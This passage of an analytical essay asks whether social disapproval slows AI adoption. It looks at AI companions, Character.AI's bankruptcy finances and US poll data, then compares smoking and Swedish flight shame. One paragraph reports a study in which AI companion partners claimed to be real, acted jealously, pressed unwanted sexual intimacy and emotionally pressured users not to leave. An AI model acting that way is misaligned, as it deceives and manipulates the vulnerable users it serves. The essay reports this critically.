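A sympathetic group can change a member's idea of what is normal. Someone whose family would be horrified by a chatbot's marriage proposal can find thousands of people who will welcome the news and help choose the ring. This weakens the outside norm even if the family's views stay the same. *The AI Amplifier Effect* takes a favourable view of such groups, because users on the Chinese platform Rednote made real friends with one another and so became less absorbed in their companions. But a group may also be a poor place to hear doubts. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI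 bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, on the grounds that it derails the conversation. The ban spares members a tiresome argument, but it also stops them discussing whether their partners feel anything, which a worried friend would ask about.

### The Friend pendant

Friend tried to sell AI companionship very publicly, as a $129 pendant. In the autumn of 2025 its founder, Avi Schiffmann, spent more than $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway, including over 11,000 cards in the carriages and about 1,000 platform posters. The advertisements had large white spaces and a few lines written in the voice of the device, such as a promise never to bail on dinner plans.

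New Yorkers wrote on the ads that the product was surveillance, that readers should make real friends, and that AI wouldn't care whether they lived or died. Photographs of the graffiti spread online. Schiffmann said he knew New Yorkers disliked AI, had expected the graffiti, and had left white space for people to comment.

The campaign drew attention, but sales were low. According to reports that autumn, total sales were about 3,000 pendants, including orders placed before the posters appeared. Even if the posters had produced every sale, the advertising would have cost over $300 per pendant, more than twice its price.

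The pendant had other problems. Wired's reviewers found it slow and rude in a review headlined *I Hate My Friend*. It also needed a phone, which could already run a companion without the pendant. Its always-listening microphone raises the same objection as Meta's glasses. So it is unclear how much embarrassment contributed to the low sales, but they fit what the toy model predicts for a product with modest benefits that users can't hide.

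The graffiti was mostly aimed at the company and at AI, but telling people to get real friends also mocked customers. A potential buyer who saw it every morning would have known what fellow passengers were likely to think.

People with AI companions seem to understand this risk. *If I Can See You* (2026) asked people in close relationships with AI about companions with a visible body, which others might notice without overhearing the conversation. One participant said, "I don't want to be a target." Another already disliked telling people about talking to AI, and expected to be seen as unable to interact with people normally. Yet in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, nine participants wanted their companions to have bodies, for touch and for sharing daily life. For some users, then, a body would make a companion better but also harder to hide, and stigma may matter more if such products improve.

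### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

In October 2025, Character.AI's chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, said it had about 20 million monthly users, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, cites an estimate of 184 million website visits a month, not counting the app. A year later the company filed for bankruptcy.

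By then Character.AI had spent two years under legal pressure. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company, saying its chatbots had contributed to his suicide, and other families followed. In October 2025, after what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) describes as growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s within a month. It limited those chats to two hours a day until then and introduced age checks.

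The ban apparently curbed use that ridicule had not, since teenagers' complaints about losing the chatbots suggest they would otherwise have carried on. Fewer than 10% of users gave their age as under 18, so on paper the company lost only a small part of its audience, though that figure would exclude teenagers who had lied about their age. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General complained that the ban covered only open-ended chat and left other features open to children.

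A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children every three hours to take a break. The law limits how the chatbots behave but doesn't require anyone to stop using them.

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep running while it reorganises or finds a buyer. In its public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it cited high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. It didn't mention ridicule or embarrassed customers.

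The accounts suggest that money was the main problem. Bot Mutiny relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration to the court:

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing costs, January to August 2026 (average) | $7.0 million |
| Highest subscription revenue | $2.8 million |
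| Highest revenue from all sources, including advertising | $5.3 million |
| Losses, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

In its best month, the company earned about half of what it spent on computing in an average month of 2025, not counting staff or legal costs. Subscriptions started at about $8 a month. At that price, $2.8 million in monthly revenue would come from about 350,000 subscribers, less than 2% of its 20 million users.

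Stigma might have kept some people from paying, since a subscription appears on a bank statement. If it halved the number of subscribers, the best month without it would have brought in $8.1 million. That is still less than the computing bill for 2025, which the extra customers would have raised. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports the company's view that legal costs contributed to its failure but that the business would have been unsustainable without them. Larger rivals can run companions at a loss or alongside other products, so Character.AI's failure is weak evidence about demand for AI companionship in general.

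Disapproval may have had an indirect effect through the law. Parents, attorneys general and legislators acted on a widely shared view that children shouldn't form attachments to chatbots, and a company with more public sympathy might have faced fewer demands. But they acted after deaths, and the suits were based on claims of harm, which don't depend on whether other people find AI companions embarrassing.

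In December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the Character.AI platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives 7 and 8 December as the dates of the court hearing on the sales. The buyer plans to keep the service running, so the bankruptcy hasn't ended adults' access to it.

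The sale affects people who rely on secrecy because users' accounts and chat histories will pass to the buyer, except those of under-18s. The company says that it isn't selling data to a data buyer, and that the transfer lets people keep their characters and conversations. A coalition of state attorneys general had already told the court that any sale must address privacy. Users can't control the risk of exposure once a bankrupt company holds their secrets, and few who confided in a character in 2024 can have expected that someone else might own the conversation in 2027.

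### Does the stigma protect people or isolate them?

The case for disapproval rests on what some companions do to keep their users. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, the AI partners of 16 young adults quickly escalated the relationship, claimed to be real and encouraged users to stay. Some acted jealously or insisted on sexual intimacy that the user didn't want. If such a product is hard to leave, disapproval that stops people from starting has some value. Half of Volpato and colleagues' participants worried about flattery, dependence or isolation.

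The case against stigmatizing companion AI is that the disapproval falls on people who are already lonely. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) found that many users turned to a companion because they were isolated, and that it could help them rehearse conversations and gain confidence with people. Once they were attached, fear of stigma could lead them to reach out to others less. Friends are also less likely to notice that the relationship is going wrong if the user hides it.

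The two sides disagree partly about timing. A norm can deter people from starting a relationship with an AI only if they know they are starting one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that these relationships often grew out of practical use, without people seeking them. Nine of Volpato and colleagues' participants described a similar drift from ordinary questions to personal ones. These people didn't decide to get an AI companion, so stigma couldn't deter them at the outset. By the time they had one, giving up the chatbot meant losing something they valued, and they could easily hide it. Stigma could plausibly deter more people from dedicated apps such as Replika, because people who download them have a fair idea of what they are for.

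They also disagree about what users would do without companion AI. Shame does some good if it leads a lonely person to a friend or a therapist, but none if it leaves them with no one to talk to. Seventeen of Volpato and colleagues' 24 participants chose AI partly to avoid being judged, which makes a friend a less likely alternative for them, at least for the problems they were most ashamed of.

Polls about chatbots in general don't settle which is more common. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 US adults, 10% said chatbots had made them less lonely, 5% said more lonely, 45% noticed no change and 40% had never used one. When Pew asked chatbot users about their relationships with other people, 13% said chatbots helped, 15% said they hurt and 72% said neither. Most of these people don't use chatbots for company, and someone who is slowly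 withdrawing from friends may not notice. A better study would spend a year following people who confide in chatbots and compare those who told a friend with those who told nobody, adjusting for how lonely they were at the start.

People could also direct their disapproval at the makers. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* recommends that developers let users end a relationship without emotional manipulation and match the level of intimacy the user shows. People can harshly criticize a product that begs its user not to leave and still be kind to the user, who may then be more willing to talk about using it.

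## National figures: rapid adoption despite public disapproval

Ridicule may have pushed some users of AI companions into private forums, but interviews with users can't show how many people it deterred from starting. We need population-wide figures to test whether disapproval has slowed AI adoption overall. In the United States, AI use has risen by about ten percentage points a year since 2024, while far more people are concerned about AI than excited by it.

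### Use and opinion since 2021

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, tracks how many Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI for any purpose. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* covers employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year, and The Decoder reports Gallup's earlier figures. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

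| Year | Adults more concerned than excited (Pew) | Employees who use AI at work (Gallup) | Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI (Bick and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 21% | – |
| 2024 | 51% | – | 44.6% |
| 2025 | 50% | 45% | 54.5% |
| 2026 | 52% | 53% | 61.8% |

Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became widely known, and has stayed within a point of 51% since. Use grew throughout. Even if disapproval slowed adoption, working-age use still rose by 17 points in under two years.

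Other polls show similar disapproval. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples, excluding opt-in polls. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though wording made a difference, since 37% of Pew's respondents chose the middle option when Pew offered one. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

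These questions are about AI and society, not a neighbour who uses ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide to the disapproval a user might meet. Many of the worried are users themselves. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, and Gottfried and colleagues report that at least 61% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. At least 27% of under-30s therefore both used chatbots and thought AI was advancing too quickly.

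Public opinion of AI worsened again in 2026. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults told Bentley University and Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Use of generative AI still rose 3.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, narrowly the largest quarterly rise in the series.

### Compared with the computer and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the adoption of generative AI with that of computers and the internet, using questions modelled on those in a US government survey that covered computers in 1984 and the internet in 2001. It measures adoption from the year of each technology's first mass-market product. Two years after the release of ChatGPT, 39% of working-age adults used generative AI. Computers had reached 20% three years after the IBM PC went on sale in 1981, and the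 internet had reached 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

The internet took until its seventh year to reach 60%, while generative AI passed 60% after about three and a half years in the economists' current series. This comparison slightly favors AI because the current series puts use in late 2024 at about 45%, higher than the paper's figure, and the early internet figures cover people of all ages.

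Launch dates are also a matter of judgement, and the economists chose theirs partly by asking ChatGPT. Popular home computers were already on sale in 1977, so an earlier starting point would make PC adoption look even slower.

Almost all of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where AI had reached 34% and the PC only 5%. At work, the figures were 27% for AI and 25% for the PC. Bick and colleagues suggest cost as a likely reason for the gap outside work, since a household had to buy a computer, whereas many chatbots are free and run on devices people already own.

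### The curve nobody can see

Comparing the spread of free chatbots with that of expensive computers reveals little about the effect of stigma. The useful comparison would be with AI's growth in a country where nobody minded its use, and no such country exists. Suppose disapproval has delayed adoption by six months. At a growth rate of ten percentage points a year, about 67% of working-age Americans would have been using generative AI in spring 2026 without that delay, rather than 62%. Even with the delay, AI would have spread faster than the internet did, and the delay would not be visible in the adoption curve.

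Disapproval could also limit how much people use AI without limiting how many use it. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by Bick and co-authors, describes use at work as widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but more than half of the people who perform a task use AI for it in fewer than 3% of job tasks. This pattern could arise because workers use AI only for tasks where nobody would object, or because they are still learning to use it. Bick and co-authors favour the second explanation, because people with at least six months' experience use AI for more of their tasks.

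### Groups that disapprove more

If disapproval slows adoption, groups that view AI more negatively should use it less, other things being equal. The table gives figures for several groups from the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues. The last column shows the share who expect AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years.

| Group of US adults | Use chatbots | Expect a negative impact |
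|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 36% |
| Women | 47% | 43% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 39% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 38% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% |
| Republicans and leaners | 49% | 37% |
| Democrats and leaners | 50% | 43% |
| Asian | 70% | 24% |
| White | 46% | 43% |

Some workplace experiments found that women are penalised more than men for using AI, yet the gender gap in chatbot use has narrowed. Men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots in 2024, but only three points more likely by February 2026, and Pew treats that gap as closed. Women still had a lower opinion of AI. Pew also changed its question between the surveys, having earlier asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, but the new wording seems unlikely to explain an eight-point shift.

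Men are still more likely than women to use AI daily (27% against 20%). Women may use it less because they expect to be judged for it, but differences in jobs and confidence could equally explain the gap. The same share of men and women use ChatGPT, but 22% of men and 13% of women use Copilot, which Microsoft builds into its office software. Men are also more likely to feel very confident with chatbots (22% against 15%). Among workers who do similar tasks, sex explains little of the difference in how much they use AI, according to Equitable Growth.

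Jobs alone can produce a gender gap in the use of a technology, as they did with the PC. In 1984 women were more likely than men to use computers at work because so many secretaries were women.

The age pattern doesn't fit the theory that disapproval holds back adoption. Adults under 30 use chatbots most and have the most negative expectations of them, while people over 65 use them least and are the least negative, partly because many of them aren't sure. Young people have more reasons to use a chatbot, at college or in a first office job, and these could easily outweigh any embarrassment. Heavy use may also have put some of them off. ChatGPT use rose over the past year in every age group except the under-30s, which could be a sign that disapproval is limiting their use. But use in that group was already high, and some of them may have moved to Gemini or another rival.

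Comparing the two parties is a better test of whether disapproval reduces AI use. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Many people's friends share their politics, so Democrats probably hear more criticism of AI from friends. Yet Democrats and Republicans use chatbots at nearly the same rate. Democrats are more likely to have degrees, which raises AI use and may hide some effect of disapproval, but education would have to cancel that effect almost exactly to produce such similar rates.

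Asian Americans fit the theory best. They have the most favorable view of AI of any group in the table and use it most, and Gottfried and colleagues found that the pattern held after controlling for gender, age, income and education. Favorable opinions may encourage use, but people who find a tool helpful also tend to think better of it. Work probably matters too, since 60% of employed Asian adults use chatbots for their jobs.

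### Use that others can see

The toy model of open and hidden use predicts that stigma will reduce AI use most where others can see it. Use is lower at work, where colleagues and managers can see at least some of it. In spring 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The economists' companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, puts personal use among all working-age adults at 54.8%.

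Many jobs offer little for a chatbot to do, which is enough to explain a gap of ten points. Only 5% of animal caretakers use AI at work, and nobody in the survey reported using it to drive a truck. Jobs where AI ought to be useful are a better test of whether disapproval limits adoption. One common method of predicting use from job tasks implies that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17% do. Disapproval might play a part, but privacy rules are the simpler explanation because the secretaries handle patients' records. By contrast, almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, roughly twice the predicted rate.

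Gallup comes closer to measuring approval. At organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager actively supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. This is consistent with workers waiting for permission, but managers may also give the most support to teams that already get a lot out of AI.

Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, more than use chatbots. This is the least visible use of AI, and readers can't easily be mocked for something the search engine put there. But convenience explains the difference just as well, because reading a summary takes no effort or decision.

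### Countries where people like AI more

Americans are unusually negative about AI. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of them judged its impact on society today to be negative and 10% positive, while most of the rest called it mixed. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. People in Southeast Asia are among the most optimistic, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*.

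South Korea looks like the strongest case for an effect of public attitudes on adoption. In a Pew survey reported in Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of Americans. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports from its own survey that Korean workers have adopted generative AI at roughly twice the American rate.

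Europe shows the opposite pattern. Americans were the most worried in Pew's survey, tied with Italians, yet American workers use AI more than European workers do. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) attribute an important part of the differences between countries to the makeup of the workforce and the kinds of firms that employ it. Whether firms actively encourage AI use also matters. Korea's lead could have similar causes.

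*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in Gallup's survey, positive feelings about AI were generally more common in countries with higher adoption, but several wealthy Western countries, including the Netherlands, Canada and the UK, were among the most worried. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that causality was the biggest unanswered question. People may use AI because they trust it, or come to trust it by using it. A country's general mood may also affect how its people answer questions about everything, including AI.

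### What non-users give as their reasons

Makridis found in Gallup's panel that most of the growth in AI use at work since 2024 has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones rather than from newcomers. In February 2026, 51% of US adults were still non-users, and 67% of that group thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year.

According to Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), only 14% of people who don't use chatbots gave fear of being judged as a major or minor reason, compared with 83% for lack of interest and 55% for not knowing how to use one.

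These answers allow a rough estimate of how much reported fear of judgement could be reducing adoption. The 14% of non-users who gave it as a reason are about 7% of all adults. If they all started using chatbots, use would rise from 49% to 56%, or about nine months' growth at the recent pace. The 3% who called it a major reason are about 1.5% of adults, or two months' growth. The 7% figure probably overstates the effect of reported fear, because most people who feared judgement presumably had other reasons as well.

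The figure could still understate social influence, since people are poor at noticing how others affect them. In a 2008 study of energy saving in California, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues found that people ranked their neighbours' behaviour as the least important reason for saving energy, although their beliefs about it predicted their own behaviour better than any of the reasons they ranked higher. People may answer "not interested" from their own judgement or because nobody in their circle uses a chatbot and everybody jokes about people who do, and Pew's question can't separate the two.

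### How far under-reporting could mislead

Nearly all these figures rely on people reporting their own AI use. If a fraction *h* of users deny it, a survey will measure a true share *U* as *U*(1 − *h*). Pew's 49% would then imply a true share of 61% if one user in five denied using AI, which is about how much students in a laboratory study under-reported asking ChatGPT for explanations. The true share would be roughly 74% if one in three denied it, as would be the case at the University of Chicago if students' guesses about their peers were right. The 74% figure is hard to believe for the whole country, where many non-users are over 65 and have little to hide.

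Users who hide their AI use could distort the measured trend more than the measured level. If a fifth of users hid their use in 2024 and none did in 2026, working-age use would really have risen from about 56% to 62%, and almost two-thirds of the recorded growth would come from users becoming willing to admit it. If shame instead grew as public opinion of AI worsened, the surveys would miss some of the growth.

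Records that don't depend on people admitting they use AI suggest that most of the growth is real. OpenAI reported over 300 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in December 2024 and 900 million in February 2026. These are one company's figures and mostly count people outside the United States, but the tripling is far too large to be explained by Americans becoming more willing to admit use. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tracked US households' activity on their home computers and found that ChatGPT use grew about as fast as surveys had suggested and reached a broadly similar level. The records exclude phones and office computers, so the true level was probably higher.

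Differences in survey method are at least as big a problem as dishonest answers. Three surveys of American workers, taken within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2025, gave very different rates of AI use on the job. The Federal Reserve's household survey found one in four, according to The Washington Times (2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, gives about 41% from the survey run by Bick and colleagues. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) implies 55%, since 45% said they never used AI at work. Some respondents may not count a writing aid built into their email as AI. Surveys also differ on whether use is rising. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists one in which use at work fell while the Gallup and Bick series rose.

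Official figures for businesses are lower still. Allen reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, less than half the share of workers who said they used it. Some of that gap may be staff using chatbots without their employers' knowledge. Some could also arise because the business figure counts all firms equally, regardless of size, while large firms could have most of the users.

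Under-reporting is most likely to distort comparisons between groups, because the groups may differ in how willing they are to admit to using AI. Women could seem to have caught up with men partly because they had become more willing to report their use. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) cites work by Liu and Wang that avoids this problem by using website traffic. Their work found that users of generative AI were disproportionately male compared with internet users in general, but the data stop in March 2024, before the gap in Pew's surveys closed. Traffic data for 2026 would show whether women's use of AI had changed or only their survey answers had.

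## Smoking and flying: two earlier attempts to use social disapproval

Chatbots have been popular for only about four years, a short time to measure how a norm affects behaviour. Health officials have spent more than thirty years making smoking socially unacceptable, and around 2019 many Swedes came to see flying as shameful. Smoking and flying both declined, but governments were also taxing them, so it is hard to tell how much of each decline came from disapproval.

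### Smoking becomes a harm to others

The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.9% in 2024. It was already down to about a quarter by the early 1990s, so roughly half of the fall came before health officials explicitly aimed to create disapproval. Denormalisation is a deliberate policy of making a common behaviour socially unacceptable. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, a Norwegian study, dates its introduction in tobacco control to the late 1990s, as a response to the industry's advertising. Denormalisation measures include bans on smoking in indoor public places and in cars with children, and on displaying cigarettes in shops.

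In the early 1990s, the US National Cancer Institute had begun to shift from persuading individual smokers to changing people's views about where anyone should smoke. California became the leading example, according to UC San Diego. Before the state banned smoking in bars in the late 1990s, its tobacco programme ran a media campaign featuring testimonials from bar workers and approached bar owners and staff directly. Smokers can regard the harm to their own lungs as a private matter, but it is harder for them to say the same of harm to bar workers.

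Indoor bans also changed what people saw. In 1970 an office worker could smoke at his desk without attracting notice. After a ban he had to stand at the building's entrance, where everyone who passed could see why he was there. The New Republic's *Smoking and stigma* describes smokers huddling outside public buildings and bars. The people still indoors saw nobody smoking, and similar evidence of other people's behaviour made drivers litter less in Cialdini's clean garage. But a ban also makes smoking inconvenient, and some people presumably smoked less just to avoid going out in the cold.

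Meanwhile cigarettes became more expensive. Between 2000 and 2006, 43 US states and the District of Columbia raised cigarette taxes a total of 70 times. Estimates of how much a 1% price rise reduces consumption range from 0.14% to 1.23%. Even a good estimate of the tax effect may include some of the effect of the norm against smoking, because a state where most people dislike smoking is probably more willing to tax it.

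### Separating disapproval from price

Benjamin Alamar and Stanton Glantz tried to separate the effect of social disapproval from that of price in *Effect of increased social unacceptability of cigarette smoking* (2006). They built an index of how unacceptable smoking was from survey answers about where it should be allowed, then used a regression to estimate how cigarette consumption varied with the index and with price. A 1% change in the index went with about the same percentage change in consumption as a 1% change in price, and the two effects were independent of each other.

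If the average American's views on smoking moved closer to those of Californians, cigarette consumption would drop by an estimated 15%, as much as it would after a tax rise of $1.17.

The calculation assumes that disapproval lowered consumption, but a regression of this kind can't establish that. A fall in smoking could also raise the index, because people who quit no longer have a personal reason to want smoking allowed in restaurants. The index measures a norm about smoking, not opinions of smokers. If the 15% is right, it is evidence of the effect of rules and expectations about smoking in particular places, and much weaker evidence of the effect of contempt for smokers.

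A much larger study in June 2026, by David Strong and his colleagues at UC San Diego, combined answers from 1.5 million Americans between 1992 and 2022 into a scale of willingness to restrict smoking. Support for restrictions rose steadily, and states with more support had lower smoking rates. The study has the same limitation, because it shows a correlation between states, which differ in many other ways.

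*Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* followed daily smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The share who thought society disapproved of smoking rose from 83% in 2002 to 87% in 2006–07, then fell to 78% by 2013–15. One possible reason for the fall is that the smokers who minded disapproval most had quit and so were no longer interviewed. More than half of those who remained still said that most of their five closest friends smoked.

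### Does shame help people quit?

For *Anti-smoking social norms are associated with increased cessation behaviours* (2018), Schoenaker, Brennan and colleagues phoned 1,348 smokers in Victoria, Australia, twice, about a week apart. In the first call, 64% said their closest friends and family disapproved of their smoking, and 31% felt embarrassed to tell people they smoked. The embarrassed smokers had 2.15 times the odds of trying to quit before the second call compared with the others, after adjusting for addiction, recent price changes and other factors. Disapproval from friends and family had no clear link with quit attempts, so it may matter mainly when smokers come to share it.

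Only about 6% of the sample tried to quit that week, so the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.19 to 3.88. Smokers who were already preparing to quit may also have felt more embarrassed for that reason. Embarrassed smokers were no more likely than others to seek help, such as calling a quitline or seeing a doctor. Only 2.7% of the sample had quit and were still not smoking at the second call, too few to show whether embarrassment helps people stay off cigarettes.

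Longer studies are less encouraging. Lozano, Thrasher and colleagues (2020), in *Smoking-related stigma*, used surveys of smokers in Mexico and Uruguay from 2008 to 2012. In Uruguay, smokers who perceived more stigma were more likely to try to quit, while in Mexico they were less likely to succeed. Neither country showed both effects, so the study does not establish that stigma prompts attempts and then undermines them.

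*The downside of tobacco control?* (Evans-Polce, Castaldelli-Maia and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 30 studies of how smokers respond to stigma. Four found only good consequences, such as quitting, and four found only bad ones, such as relapse or isolation. Five found both, and five found no significant effect. Some smokers accepted the stereotype but applied it to other people, such as heavier smokers or those who smoked around children, so they could agree with anti-smoking messages and keep smoking.

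Almost all of this evidence is correlational. An experiment described in The Carlat Report's *Stigmatizing Smoking* tested cause and effect by reminding some smokers of the negative stereotype about them. The reminder made them more inclined to smoke. But the comparison group saw nothing about smoking, so any mention of cigarettes might have had the same effect. The researchers also observed people only briefly, whereas stigma builds up over years.

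### Hiding it from the doctor

In a 2005 telephone survey in New York City, 8% of 835 smokers said they had ever kept their smoking secret from a doctor or other health care provider. Those who felt that others looked down on them for smoking had nearly three times the odds of having done so. In a national survey for the anti-smoking foundation Legacy (*National Survey*, PR Newswire, 2012), 13% of smokers hadn't told their provider that they smoked. Both figures could be too low because of social desirability bias.

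Parents interviewed for *Stigma and Smoking in the Home* described hiding their smoking from their families and called themselves "bad" or "horrendous". Concealment also keeps smokers from getting some of the help they need. Low-income Australians interviewed for *I'm not strong enough; I'm not good enough* were reluctant to use support services because they felt ashamed of smoking and of having failed to stop. It is unclear how common this reluctance is, because embarrassment made no measurable difference to seeking help in the Victorian survey.

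Still, if about nine in ten smokers told their doctors, concealment can't explain much of the fall in recorded smoking. Smokers mostly went outside to smoke, cut down or quit. Smoke is hard to hide, and in a country with indoor bans and high taxes, people who smoke in secret still face both.

### Bayer and Burris on using stigma

The AIDS epidemic had taught health officials to oppose stigma, because marginalising people at risk could undermine HIV prevention. Bayer and Stuber (2006), in *Tobacco control, stigma, and public health*, pointed out that the anti-tobacco movement had nevertheless helped to stigmatise smokers. In *Stigma and the ethics of public health* (2008), Bayer asked whether using stigma might sometimes reduce behaviour that leads to disease and death, and what that would mean for human rights. He argued that this could sometimes be justified.

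In *Stigma, ethics and policy* (2008), the legal scholar Scott Burris rejected Bayer's claim that stigma is a matter of degree. Drawing on Goffman, he argued that stigmatising even very harmful behaviour is a "losing public health practice".

If stigma can be mild, officials can weigh a small loss of standing for smokers against the lives saved, as they weigh the cost of a tax. If stigma always marks someone as a lesser kind of person, there is no small loss to weigh. Smoking looks like a favourable case for Bayer because smokers can escape the stigma by quitting. But 82% of the smokers in the Victorian survey had already tried to quit at least once, so quitting wasn't easy for many of them.

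Burris and Bayer also disagree about whether stigma works, and the evidence on quitting doesn't settle that. Burris's side can point out that the estimate by Alamar and Glantz concerns rules about where people may smoke, which a government could promote without insulting anyone. Bayer's side can reply that such rules are hard to separate from stigma in practice. According to the Norwegian study, denormalisation has contributed to stigma against the remaining smokers even where nobody openly intended it.

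Some philosophers would judge each campaign separately, by whether the people it affects could reasonably reject it. A poster about a barmaid's lungs probably passes that test more easily than one calling smokers disgusting. Some of those affected accept the stigma. In interviews about lung cancer screening for *As for stigma?* (2026), Australians described smoking restrictions as both effective and stigmatising, and one called the stigma "a necessary evil". That could be a considered judgement, or a sign of how thoroughly some smokers have adopted other people's view of them.

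### Flight shame in Sweden

The Swedish word *flygskam*, or flight shame, is the feeling that flying is wrong because of its effect on the environment. The singer Staffan Lindberg popularised it, according to International Business Times' *Climate Change*, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg made the cause famous. In 2019 passenger numbers at the ten airports run by the state-owned company Swedavia fell by 4%, from a record 42 million to just over 40 million. Travel Weekly's *Sweden partly blames air traffic decline on flight shaming* reports that domestic traffic fell by 9% and international by 2%.

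Swedavia's spokesman blamed the climate debate along with the aviation tax, the weak krona and worries about the economy. Persson and Lokrantz (2020) examined these and several other causes in *En svensk flygmarknad i förändring*, written for the Swedish Transport Agency.

| Competing cause | What the traffic figures show |
|---|---|
| Ticket tax from April 2018 | Domestic traffic fell in every month from May 2018 to the end of 2019 |
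| Airlines that failed or left routes | Skellefteå–Stockholm lost 30.5% of its passengers in 2019 after one of its two airlines stopped flying there |
| Strike by SAS pilots, late April 2019 | April had the largest domestic fall of the year, 15.4% |
| Weak krona | Holidays abroad cost more, yet international traffic fell less than domestic |
| Weaker economy in 2019 | In the past, the economy has explained changes in international traffic better than domestic |

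Domestic traffic started to fall three months before Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, which is evidence against shame as the main cause. The timing fits the tax better, but in 2019 the tax added only 61 kronor, about $6, to a domestic flight or one within Europe. The Local's *People in Sweden are taking fewer domestic flights* (2019) quotes the airline BRA blaming higher ticket prices, which it attributed to fuel, the krona and the tax. However, an airline has an incentive to blame a tax rather than its customers' guilt about flying.

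In the second quarter of 2019, passenger numbers fell more in Sweden than in Norway and Denmark, and rose by 6% in Finland, so something particular to Sweden was reducing air travel. It could have been the climate debate, the country's new tax or its currency, and these causes may have reinforced one another. Persson and Lokrantz suggest that the tax may have put people off partly as a signal, in which case some of its effect came from a social norm.

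Surveys found far more concern about climate change than willingness to fly less. In a Sifo poll of 2,101 people, 83% said drastic action was necessary to prevent climate change. A third had changed their habits, but more often by recycling more, driving less or eating less meat than by flying less. In a 2018 survey by the travel agency Ticket, 25% were willing to give up domestic flights and only 10% were willing to give up flights abroad.

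A separate Swedish study asked people why they had stopped flying. Four in five said the main reason was learning more about flying's environmental impact, and only a few mentioned shame. People may prefer to credit their own knowledge, much as the Californians in the energy study underrated their neighbours' influence. Persson and Lokrantz concluded that the climate debate probably explained part of the fall but was unlikely to be the largest cause.

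The pandemic then made the question almost impossible to answer, since in 2020 people stopped flying for reasons unrelated to the climate. Swedish traffic was still well below its 2019 level in 2024, and domestic flights had recovered least. Video meetings are a likely explanation, because work trips made up a larger share of domestic than of international travel. In July 2025 the government abolished the ticket tax, one of the measures that had accompanied flight shame.

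### Why smoking changed more than flying

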